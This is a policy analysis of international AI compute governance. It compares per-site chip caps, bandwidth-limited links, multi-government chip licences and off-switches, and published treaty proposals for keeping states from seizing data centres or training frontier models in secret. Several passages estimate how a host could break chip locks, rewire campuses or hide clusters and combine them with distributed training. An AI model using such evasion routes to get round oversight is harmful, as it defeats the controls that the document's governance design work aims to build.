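To get around the cap, a host has to obtain more chips or combine several sites, so inspectors need to know where the chips are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how a server at a known location could send a chip a request and use the delay before the reply to estimate how far away the chip is. But a reply from a chip 10 kilometres further away arrives only about 0.1 milliseconds later, and network congestion can change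 the delay by more than that. Remote checks could therefore show that a chip is in the right region, but probably not that it is on the right campus.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues point out political obstacles to limiting how densely countries place their chips. Companies build data centres close together in places like Northern Virginia because power and internet connections are good there. Armed forces are unlikely to let others find out exactly where their chips are.

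Even so, this design is the closest to being ready. The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It estimate that governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks. Intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. According to the notes, a treaty could cover sites above 100,000 in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, although this staging would give states more time to hide chips. Breaking up the largest campuses would take much longer, because the chips would need new buildings and power elsewhere.

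### Small groups of chips with slow links between them

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed the "fixed set", a group of chips that exchange data quickly with each other but very slowly with anything outside the group. A site could then hold many chips without being able to use them as one large cluster.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable version. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, exchanges data only with authorised chips and limits how many others it can connect to. Only a trusted authority can raise the limit.

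*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes putting the limit in the network equipment instead. A physical switch would have a fast and a slow setting, and inspectors and cameras would check its position without needing to see any code or weights.

This works because the text that goes in and out during inference is far smaller than the updates that training requires. The study calculates the traffic in each direction for a group of 128 H100s working on Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights:

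| Traffic | Data per second | Multiple of the proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 131 gigabytes | About 1,000,000 |
| Low-communication training | 13.1 megabytes | About 100 |
| Text inference | 85 kilobytes | 0.7 |
| Proposed limit (1 megabit per second) | 125 kilobytes | 1 |

The figure for low-communication training assumes that the groups send a hundredth as much data a hundredth as often. Even then, the limit would make training about 100 times slower. A pipeline split between the groups would process about 12.5 tokens per second, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's actual training.

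Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a limit a thousand times higher, 1 gigabit per second for each rack of 72 chips. This leaves room for faster chips and for images. The company relies on two other obstacles to training:

- Each rack has enough memory to run a model with 6 trillion weights but only a small part of what is needed to train one with 60 trillion, which would take 36 to 71 racks.
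- A router sends each request to a randomly chosen rack, which makes it hard for the racks to work together.

Lucid Computing estimates that training the larger model would take at least 350 times as long as usual. The estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis, and the company had not yet built or tested the design. The estimate also assumes that auditors, rather than the operator, decide which racks each router serves. If the operator decided, training could take as little as 25 times as long as usual. The company makes no such claim for models that fit in a single rack, and the low-communication traffic in the table above would fit within the design's limit.

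The main problem for a pooled regime is that these limits would also stop the sanctioned run. Sending one of the 288-terabit updates in the ocean example would take nine years at 1 megabit per second and 3.3 days at 1 gigabit per second. The regime would have to open the fast connections for approved runs, and while they were open, each campus could work as one large cluster.

A limit of 1 megabit per second would slow other work too. Loading Llama into a group's memory would take about 75 days, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests allowing occasional fast transfers, such as once every 48 hours. In reinforcement learning, sending a 3-gigabyte weight update like those in the Composer 2 run would take nearly seven hours. At Lucid Computing's higher limit, the update would take 24 seconds, but developers would have to move web searches and code execution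 outside the racks, and would find debugging and fine-tuning much harder.

A host in control of a campus could replace the network equipment, probably in less than four months, the shortest time in which an entire frontier data centre has been built. Slow links therefore add little to a catch-up time of several years. They are more useful against a host that lets the inspectors stay and tries to disguise a large job as permitted work.

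Limits built into the chips would be harder to remove than limits in the network, but they would also make broken chips harder to replace. They require changes to the hardware or its built-in software, while the network version needs only minor changes to existing equipment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts "modest near-term benefits" from fixed sets and says that better distributed training could quickly erode those benefits.

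### Licences that need several governments

Licensing leaves the chips connected but stops them unless they keep receiving permission to work. O'Gara and colleagues describe three parts: a licence for a set amount of work, a meter that counts the work, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when that amount is used up. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions on some of its chips.

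Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits called security blocks into every AI chip. Each block controls a simple function that the chip can't do without:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to a licensing authority.
2. The authority signs the number with a secret key and returns the result as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuit and increases its allowance.
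4. Each operation reduces the allowance. At zero, the block stops the function it controls.

The random number is new each time, so an old licence won't work again. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so after a power cut a site would need new licences to continue.

Several governments can share control of the signing key, just as they can share a key to the model's weights. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar rule, in which several parties have to approve a change to the restrictions built into chips, so no single party can impose excessive ones. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also suggests that chips could require signed messages from several parties.

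These licences permit an amount of computing, whatever the job. Harack and colleagues discuss a licence that would unlock the chips only for one training plan, with its code, data and settings, but they call the idea speculative. Approvers could then refuse, for example, to license any large job that used fewer than five sites, but inspectors would have to check that the chips were working on the approved run.

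The system would place little burden on the sanctioned run if it worked well. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. However, a late licence or a fault in the blocks could stop legitimate work.

The locks are much less certain to hold after a seizure. Petrie designed them mainly to resist a secret, well-funded non-state project, and treats a government with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious case. Harack and colleagues warn that, for powerful states, "unrestricted physical access to hardware undermines all potential hardware governance". It is uncertain whether any particular state would break the locks.

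The published estimates of readiness also assume an easier case. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It estimate that secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and weaker ones months. These figures are for a state that tries to cheat secretly and fears getting caught, but a host that has openly seized a site no longer has that fear.

Existing chips might get a simpler form of licensing sooner. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that a software update could add it within a year to chips that already have some fairly common security features. The think tank CNAS (2024) recommends making chips tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves permanent traces. This could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally, but it wouldn't deter a host that has expelled them.

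New chips with built-in locks would also take time to replace the old ones. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every ten months, and every new chip had a lock, half of the stock would have locks after ten months and seven eighths after 30 months. A treaty that slowed chip production would leave unlocked chips in use for longer.

### One approval from request to shutdown

Suppose eight countries each host a 1.25-gigawatt site with about 460,000 chips. Each government has one vote, and a licence needs five. The project wants to carry out the 105-day example run. Licences last three days, and the sites renew them every two days. An approval could work like this:

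1. The project submits a training plan with its code, data and settings, a list of chips and the planned 5 × 10^28 FLOP. It also files a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the plan.
2. Experts from the eight countries examine the plan, while inspectors confirm which chips are at each site.
3. The security blocks generate their random numbers. At about 10 kilobytes per chip, each site sends 4.6 gigabytes to the licensing authority.
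4. Five governments sign. The authority's equipment checks that the signatures come from five different governments, then creates the licences.
5. Training begins, and the allowances fall. Every two days, the sites send new random numbers and the governments vote again. The spare day gives engineers time to fix a broken connection.
6. When the run ends, the governments stop renewing the licences. The chips stop within three days unless the governments have approved other work for them.

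Suppose one host seizes its site on day 84, when the run is 80% complete. The other governments refuse to renew that site's licences but keep approving the other seven, which finish the run about three days late. The host has a full checkpoint but would need 160 days to finish alone. If the locks hold, its chips stop within three days, after less than 2% of that work.

With 30-day licences, the host could do 19% of the remaining work. If it seized the site when the run was 95% complete, it could do three quarters of the remaining work. Shorter licences therefore protect the model better, but they make the run depend on reliable communication. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physically transported storage devices as backups.

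Unlike a per-site cap, a licence also limits how long the host can run the model on the seized chips. But a host with four allies among the eight governments could license its own site, and any four governments could stop the whole run within three days by refusing to renew.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers supermajorities, vetoes and a baseline set of rules as a fallback. The fallback rules could, for example, let chips keep serving users while governments argued about a training run.

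### Links and schedulers under international control

An international body could own the fibre between the sites, the switches at both ends, and the scheduler (the software that assigns jobs to chips). A job could then use several sites only if the body connected them.

This would hardly slow the sanctioned run, which needs links between sites and a scheduler anyway. But a fault in the scheduler could stop every site, so the body would need backup schedulers in several countries.

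A host could take over the switches on its territory and connect its own sites through domestic fibre, but it could not reopen a link that a foreign site had closed at the other end. The body would have no control over a job that stayed within one site.

Combining international links with small groups would come closest to a technical rule that large jobs work only across sites. Suppose each group is just large enough to train the example pool's 72-trillion-weight model. If memory needs grow in proportion to the model, that takes about 290 racks and 40 megawatts. An 800-megawatt site would have 20 such groups, with no fast links between them. Each group's only fast link would go to a hub abroad that combines the updates.

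If the other countries cut these links, the site would be split into 20 small clusters. One cluster alone would need 25,000 days, or 68 years, to repeat the run.

With low-communication training, the 20 groups would together send about 24 terabits per second abroad, slightly more than one fibre pair in the Anjana cable can carry. But the pool would have 250 separate copies of the model. Under Epoch AI's rule for the efficiency lost to additional copies, the run would need about 2.9 times as much compute and last about 290 days instead of 100. Synchronous training would avoid this loss, but each site would need about 20 times as much fibre capacity, and the hub would need equipment to add up all the gradients.

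A host could still install new cables between the groups, so this protection would last only until the host had rewired the campus. Chips that could exchange data only with authorisation could make it last longer, if the host couldn't bypass that restriction.

Much of the technology for international links already exists. Building equipment that rival governments trust is harder. Lucid Computing suggests that both sides could design the network devices together, or each install its own device on the same line.

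Such an institution also has precedents. Harack and colleagues judge that agreements to pool resources can already be verified, because shared institutions usually give their members enough information to detect misuse. They mention the European Coal and Steel Community, whose members pooled industries that mattered to their security and prosperity.

### One large site that others can switch off

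A regime could put all its chips on one campus instead of capping the size of sites, and give other states the means to disable that campus. They could refuse to renew the licences or, as a last resort, attack it. The treaty notes on If Anyone Builds It argue that gathering chips in known places makes them easier to destroy if a country persists in breaking the agreement.

The sanctioned run would avoid the splitting loss, saving about five days in the example, and would need no long-distance fibre. But a false alarm or technical fault could stop everything at once. If someone destroyed all the licensing keys, the chips would never work again, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several locations.

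A complete shutdown would also interrupt other work on the same chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) considers a shutdown too drastic for many threats and calls for hardware that can slow AI work gradually. Other states might be more willing to act on an ambiguous warning if they had this option.

How much the locks help depends on how long they hold, since the time to break them adds to the catch-up time. Suppose the host seizes the site when the run is 80% complete and needs 60 days to break the locks. If the whole pool is on one campus, the remaining training takes another 20 days, so the host finishes 80 days after the seizure. If the host has seized only one of eight equal sites, it needs 220 days. Locks add a fixed delay, while a smaller site multiplies the training time. If the locks fail immediately, the host with the large campus finishes in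 20 days.

If the run is already complete, the host has to wait 60 days to use the model in either case. But the large campus can then run eight times as many copies.

More locks would help only if they failed for different reasons. Harack and colleagues give the example of two verification mechanisms with 20% and 5% chances of failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%. But a host that has seized a campus can work on all the locks at once, and a method that defeats one may help defeat the others.

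This design therefore needs more reliable locks than a design with small sites does. Until chips with such locks are in use, other states would have to rely on withholding spare parts, cutting power where they can, or using force.

### The same bandwidth can carry training updates and stolen weights

Some proposals limit the data leaving a facility to prevent theft of model weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses one by Greenblatt, which limits uploads so strictly that copying a model would take impractically long. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and says that operators could build them today with proven technology.

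Cross-site training conflicts with such limits. With data parallelism, an update is about as large as the model, so a link that can deliver the update quickly can deliver a stolen copy of the model just as quickly.

The table compares three uses of a 300-megawatt site with the example pool's model. It relies on the earlier estimates of 36 terabytes for a 4-bit copy and 67,000 sessions at 50 tokens per second, with four bytes per token.

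| Use of the link | Outgoing capacity needed | Time to send a copy of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | About 0.1 gigabits per second | 31 days |
| Low-communication training | 1,200 gigabits per second | 4 minutes |
| Synchronous training | 6,000,000 gigabits per second | 0.05 seconds |

An inference site could run on much less bandwidth. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that text could be compressed to less than one bit per token. At one bit per token, all the sessions would fit into 3.4 megabits per second, and copying the model at that rate would take 2.7 years. A regime would have to assume that thieves could compress the model too. At one bit per weight, copying it would take about eight months.

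A training site can't operate under such a limit, but the regime could divide its sites by task. Inference sites would have low-bandwidth links, and training sites would have high-bandwidth links only to each other. If the training sites already held the same model, these links wouldn't give anyone access to weights they didn't already have. The training sites' internet connections could stay low-bandwidth.

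This arrangement would work less well for reinforcement learning, because the sites that generate text need frequent weight updates. But the updates flow into these sites and the text flows out, so separate limits for each direction could allow fast updates without making it easier to steal the model.

Licences would also need some outgoing bandwidth, which Petrie notes may worry operators of data centres with no outside connection. In the eight-site example, each site sends 4.6 gigabytes every two days. Even if a thief could replace all this data with stolen weights, copying the 36-terabyte model would take 43 years.

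If training sites had high-bandwidth links between them, inspectors could no longer rule out a large job on the grounds that bandwidth was too low. They would have to examine the traffic itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device for this, so far only as a schematic design. The device would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later verification.

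The simplest check would be to measure how much data each site sends and where it goes. In the ocean example, inspectors would expect each site to send 288 terabits every 240 seconds, only to other approved sites. Extra data or an unknown destination would be a reason to investigate.

Inspectors could also check whether an update came from the approved run. They would take the weights from before the update, repeat the declared training on a cluster that all the parties trusted, and compare the results. This cluster would have to be large, since 40 megawatts would be enough to repeat only about 13% of the work of one 300-megawatt site. If a site secretly used some of its chips for something else, it would process less text than it declared, and these checks could expose the difference.

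Traffic on the links would not reveal a separate job that kept its data within one site. Inspectors would have to account for all the site's chips to find one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest comparing the declared work with measurements such as power use, and intercepting the data that chips exchange within a site. They expect that states could get around these technical checks until researchers solve several open problems, including how to confirm from intercepted traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start much sooner, but they could continue only while the host allowed them.

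## How do existing proposals choose between small sites and large ones?

Most published proposals set rules for which countries hold the chips, how large a training run can be, or who can switch the machines off, rather than relying on small sites. The size of each site follows from those rules.

| Proposal | Where the compute goes | Largest permitted run | Main protection against seizure | Distributed training |
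|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's international project | Half in the United States, the rest in other member countries | 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen | Off-switches and divided weights | Needed if one run uses sites in several countries |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Monitored facilities, preferably few | 10^24 FLOP, with exceptions | Inspection, then sanctions or force | Restricts research on some methods |
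| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Nearly all American chips in one foreign country, nearly all Chinese chips in another | Whatever stays under a rising limit on capabilities | Each rival can stop or destroy the other's chips | Research is public, but slow outside links make it hard |
| A few international facilities | Most frontier compute in a few remote places | Set by an international organisation | Off-switches and outside intervention | Not needed, and a threat to monitoring |

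### Half of the compute in one country

The January 2026 note from Forethought proposes a project structured like Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

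Votes would be allocated according to investment. The United States would have 52% of them, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

The note puts half of the data centres in the United States because this makes the project more attractive to Washington, and because electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand than in other likely founding countries. Under the catch-up formula, a government with half of the example pool could repeat the pool's 105-day run in about 200 days. If the other eight founders split the rest equally, each would have about 6% and need 1,600 days. The siting therefore protects well against defection by Canada or Germany but does little to protect against defection by the United States, which is the danger that the off-switches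 and divided weights are meant to prevent.

The project would also do much larger training runs than companies would do without it. This is meant to give it a large enough lead over outsiders to slow down at dangerous moments. But it also makes half of the pool more powerful. If the project's run were ten times larger than the largest private run would have been, the American half could do a run of that private size in about 20 days.

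The off-switches and encryption would therefore have to withstand tampering by the United States, the member best placed to defeat them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, so American engineers would know the hardware well. The Netherlands could stop supplying chipmaking machines, but that would affect the supply of new chips over several years and leave the chips already in American data centres running.

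The note argues that the likely alternatives would also leave the United States dominant, either through a national project or through its companies, and that the country will not accept any limits without an American majority. The author is confident that many of the specifics are wrong and offers them for others to criticise and improve. Still, the example pool needs a national cap of 14% to provide two years of catch-up time, which is far below 50%. A regime that accepts the larger share gets almost none of its protection from where the chips are located.

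### Banning the large runs

MIRI's draft agreement avoids most of the conflict by not having large sanctioned runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets three limits:

- Nobody may do a training run above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took.
- Further training of models that already exist may not exceed 10^23 FLOP.
- Any run above 10^22 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

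A thousand H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed could do 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Runs permitted without special authorisation would not need a large campus or fast links between sites. The agreement's technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but the United States and China could each veto them.

The draft also allows limits on bandwidth, which suit this regime well because it has no large sanctioned run for them to stop.

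However, the draft would consolidate chips rather than keep sites small, to make the chips easier to monitor and, if necessary, disable. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. They could not use so many locations that monitoring became infeasible, and the technical body could order them to consolidate further.

Existing campuses could stay where they are and keep serving users. But the limit on training would not slow a host that broke the agreement and seized an 800-megawatt site. At the speeds assumed for the example pool, the host could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in about 36 minutes and a 10^27 FLOP run in 25 days.

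MIRI's researchers acknowledge that if the world kept its AI chips, a country that broke the agreement might move too quickly for others to stop it. If the world instead decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, that country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. The researchers chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing models, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement would be enough.

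A per-site cap could add some delay to larger runs without affecting the permitted ones. A site capped at about 55 megawatts would need a year for a run of 10^27 FLOP, but less than nine hours for a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP. A 10-gigawatt pool would need about 180 such sites. That is a lot to inspect, though the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities.

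No practical cap would give the same protection against runs just above the legal limit, because about 32 H100s are enough to do 10^24 FLOP in a year. The regime has to find and stop runs of that size rather than rely on a cap.

The technology for checking what chips are doing is another weak point. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes as a non-expert that the tools are not ready, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inspectors can confirm that a building is switched off, but its host could switch it back on.

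The draft would also require far more political agreement than a cap on sites, because it would stop the development of more capable general models, potentially for decades, and restrict research. MIRI's researchers accept that the United States and China were not worried enough to agree to this in 2025, and propose a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures. Governments that want an international project to train frontier models would still have to work out how to allow large training runs while keeping sites small, a problem the ban avoids.

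### Putting each rival's chips in another country

Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, lets training continue. In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, companies train their models in monitored data centres, and both governments raise the limit on capabilities at the same rate.

Forethought's sympathetic critique, *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, describes an unusual arrangement in which the United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running. If either country broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres. The AI Futures Project calls this arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction".

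Moving the chips abroad makes it harder for their owner to take control of them, but it gives the host country and its neighbours a chance to do so. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with their own interests. He also argues that deliberately vulnerable data centres could tempt a government to seize or attack them first, or to destroy them during a false alarm.

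Mongolia shares a long border with China. If Chinese forces seized the American data centres there, China would have both the chips and the ability to send the messages that keep them running. The lock would protect against the United States but not against China, unless the chips also needed messages from Washington. The same problem would arise if the United States seized Chinese data centres in Canada.

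One of Forethought's suggestions would make such a seizure easier. The United States could be barred from having any military presence near its data centres, so that it could not defend them after breaking the deal. American forces would then also be too far away to protect the data centres from anyone else.

Forethought reports that in the scenario the world's total compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. A site with 1% of the total in 2033 would have about as much computing power as the whole world had in 2030. A cap written as a share of the pool would therefore do little to stop a host from training the models that worried governments when they signed the deal.

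Plan A's security rules also favour large campuses for training. *Introducing Plan A* describes data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model's weights would take decades. Connections that slow could not carry training updates between sites, so each company would have to fit its largest runs on one campus or build separate fast links between training sites.

Forethought worries most about the deal failing after this growth. The plan is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and rapidly produce better AI systems. Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that every tenfold increase in compute makes this process about five times faster. By that estimate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

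On those figures, other governments would have very little time to detect a breach and destroy the chips, and they would also have to be willing to do it. If the United States broke the deal, China would have to destroy American data centres knowing that its own would probably be destroyed next. Some chips would survive in storage, and most of those would be American. In the 2040 scenario, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to about a tenth after such an exchange.

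If sites were small, a seizure would require a much less drastic response. The other countries could disconnect the seized site and continue training on the rest of the pool, without giving up their own chips. They might be more willing to do this, and they could act before they were certain what the host intended.

The plan relies on mutually assured compute destruction to address this danger. The threat is meant to deter both sides, so that neither has to carry it out. Forethought is not convinced, and suggests holding the amount of compute steady and letting algorithms improve slowly instead. If this went badly, governments could build more data centres later, whereas destroying valuable ones would be much harder.

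Another objection, made in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* on the forum LessWrong, is that the AI Futures Project gives the two governments no procedure for settling ordinary disagreements about which kinds of training to allow. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree. One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thought open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even without a better design.

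Friedman notes that the authors do not expect the plan to work smoothly. Their individual estimates of the chance that it happens range from 3% to 15%, and they see about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Given that risk, it matters a great deal what each host would have on its territory if the agreement collapsed.

### A few sites that everyone can switch off

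An international organisation could instead gather most frontier compute in a few secure, remote facilities. Every member state could help stop dangerous work there, first through shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, by force. Under this view, dispersed compute would be harder to monitor, because developers are getting better at training across many sites and can already run models without a central site.

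The organisation could become dangerously powerful, so member states would keep their own means of stopping it. But if a host defeated the off-switches, it could repeat the example pool's 100-day single-campus run in 100 days if all the pool's compute were on its campus, or in 300 days if it had only one of three equal sites.

A remote location helps if the host is weak and nobody else can reach the site easily, but the host's weakness becomes a problem if a powerful neighbour can reach it. The organisation would have to choose places that other states could attack but not capture, and a large campus is much more valuable to capture than to destroy.

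### Where governments and companies are building now

Companies and governments are already making decisions that a future regime would have to accept. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At full size, it would have half the power capacity of the example pool. Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have two million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, or about 22% of the pool's computing power. A host with that much computing power could repeat the pool's run in about 460 days, or do a run of 10^27 FLOP in about nine days.

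The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranked the United States and the UAE as the most competitive countries for building AI data centres, mainly because large projects move fastest there. A one-year delay would cost an American facility more than a doubling of electricity prices would, and it would drop the United States to fifth place, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

Delays could therefore be a bigger drawback of dispersal than the expense of fibre. A regime that spread its sites evenly would have to build in countries where projects take much longer. Germany, one of the founders in Forethought's plan, had the longest timelines in the ranking. Safety from war also matters. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that an 18-month delay from fighting in the Middle East would drop the UAE to fourth.

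Brookings asks which assets and workloads can go in which countries, and under what conditions, rather than whether to build abroad at all. A regime could use this approach to keep the weights of its best model away from the hosts it trusts least. But a host that seized a site could use the chips for anything, so the regime would still need to limit the number of chips at each site.

European plans start from smaller sites. The European Commission said in 2025 that it wanted to support AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. A November 2025 blueprint for middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China, would pool European and allied facilities of about the same size.

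Those sites are still large enough to train a dangerous model. A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take just under four months on a hundred thousand H100s and about a month and a half on the same number of Nvidia GB300s.

The middle powers would still have a reason to train across sites. Ten facilities with 100,000 GB300 chips each would together have about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has now, though no single facility could match it. These countries could combine small sites with a joint training run, because each host would get a facility and would need the others to compete. The pool would not protect them from the United States or China, which could keep building larger campuses unless they also joined.

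### Cross-site training could help people outside the regime

A regime that trains a frontier model across small sites may have to make low-communication methods work at a scale nobody has tried. The same methods could help someone combine several hidden clusters, each too small for inspectors to notice.

MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* restricts research on distributed training methods that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities. In practice, it is hard to restrict only those methods, because a method for combining updates from ten declared sites would also work for ten secret ones.

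Under the draft's limits, a set of 16 H100s can stay outside the monitored facilities, but it would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training. Distributed training across eight such sets would shorten this to about three months if no compute were lost, or four and a half months under Epoch AI's rule for the compute lost with eight replicas. At the draft's 2025 price of about $500,000 per set, the chips for all eight would cost around $4 million.

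Linking the sets for such a run would break the agreement, but inspectors would have to find them first. Methods for training across linked sets are already public. Covenant-72B, which volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections, used about half the compute that the draft permits.

Better methods for training across sites would also help a larger secret project. Suppose inspectors miss 1.5% of the chips in a 10-gigawatt pool, the share that Plan A predicts. Those chips would draw 150 megawatts. On one campus, they could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about 133 days, but a campus that size is hard to hide. If their owner spread them over 15 sites of 10 megawatts each, the run would take about 225 days under Epoch AI's rule. If the regime's research halved the extra compute needed to train across sites, the run would finish about 45 days sooner.

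The regime's research would help such a project, but finding the chips would matter much more. Outsiders might benefit most from knowing which settings work for very large models and which errors build up over a long run, because published experiments provide little evidence on either.

A regime could keep those results secret. MIRI's draft has a category for research that may continue under supervision, which could include work on cross-site training at declared facilities. But member governments that took part in the research would still know the methods, and they are the ones that could seize a site.

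Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms, and governments would decide which ones were too dangerous to use. Forethought warns that a country breaking the deal could immediately use all the banned techniques. In a discussion of the scenario, a commenter proposed restricting the spread of AI research much more tightly. An author from the AI Futures Project replied that this would have some benefits but would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and companies' safety claims.

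The training method also affects this risk. For a run as large as the example, synchronous training over dedicated fibre needs links of several petabits per second, which a secret project would struggle to build unnoticed. A regime with all its sites on one landmass could use this method and publish little that would help anyone with scattered chips and ordinary connections. If its sites were on several continents, it would have to pay for many more undersea cables or develop the low-communication methods that a secret project would want.
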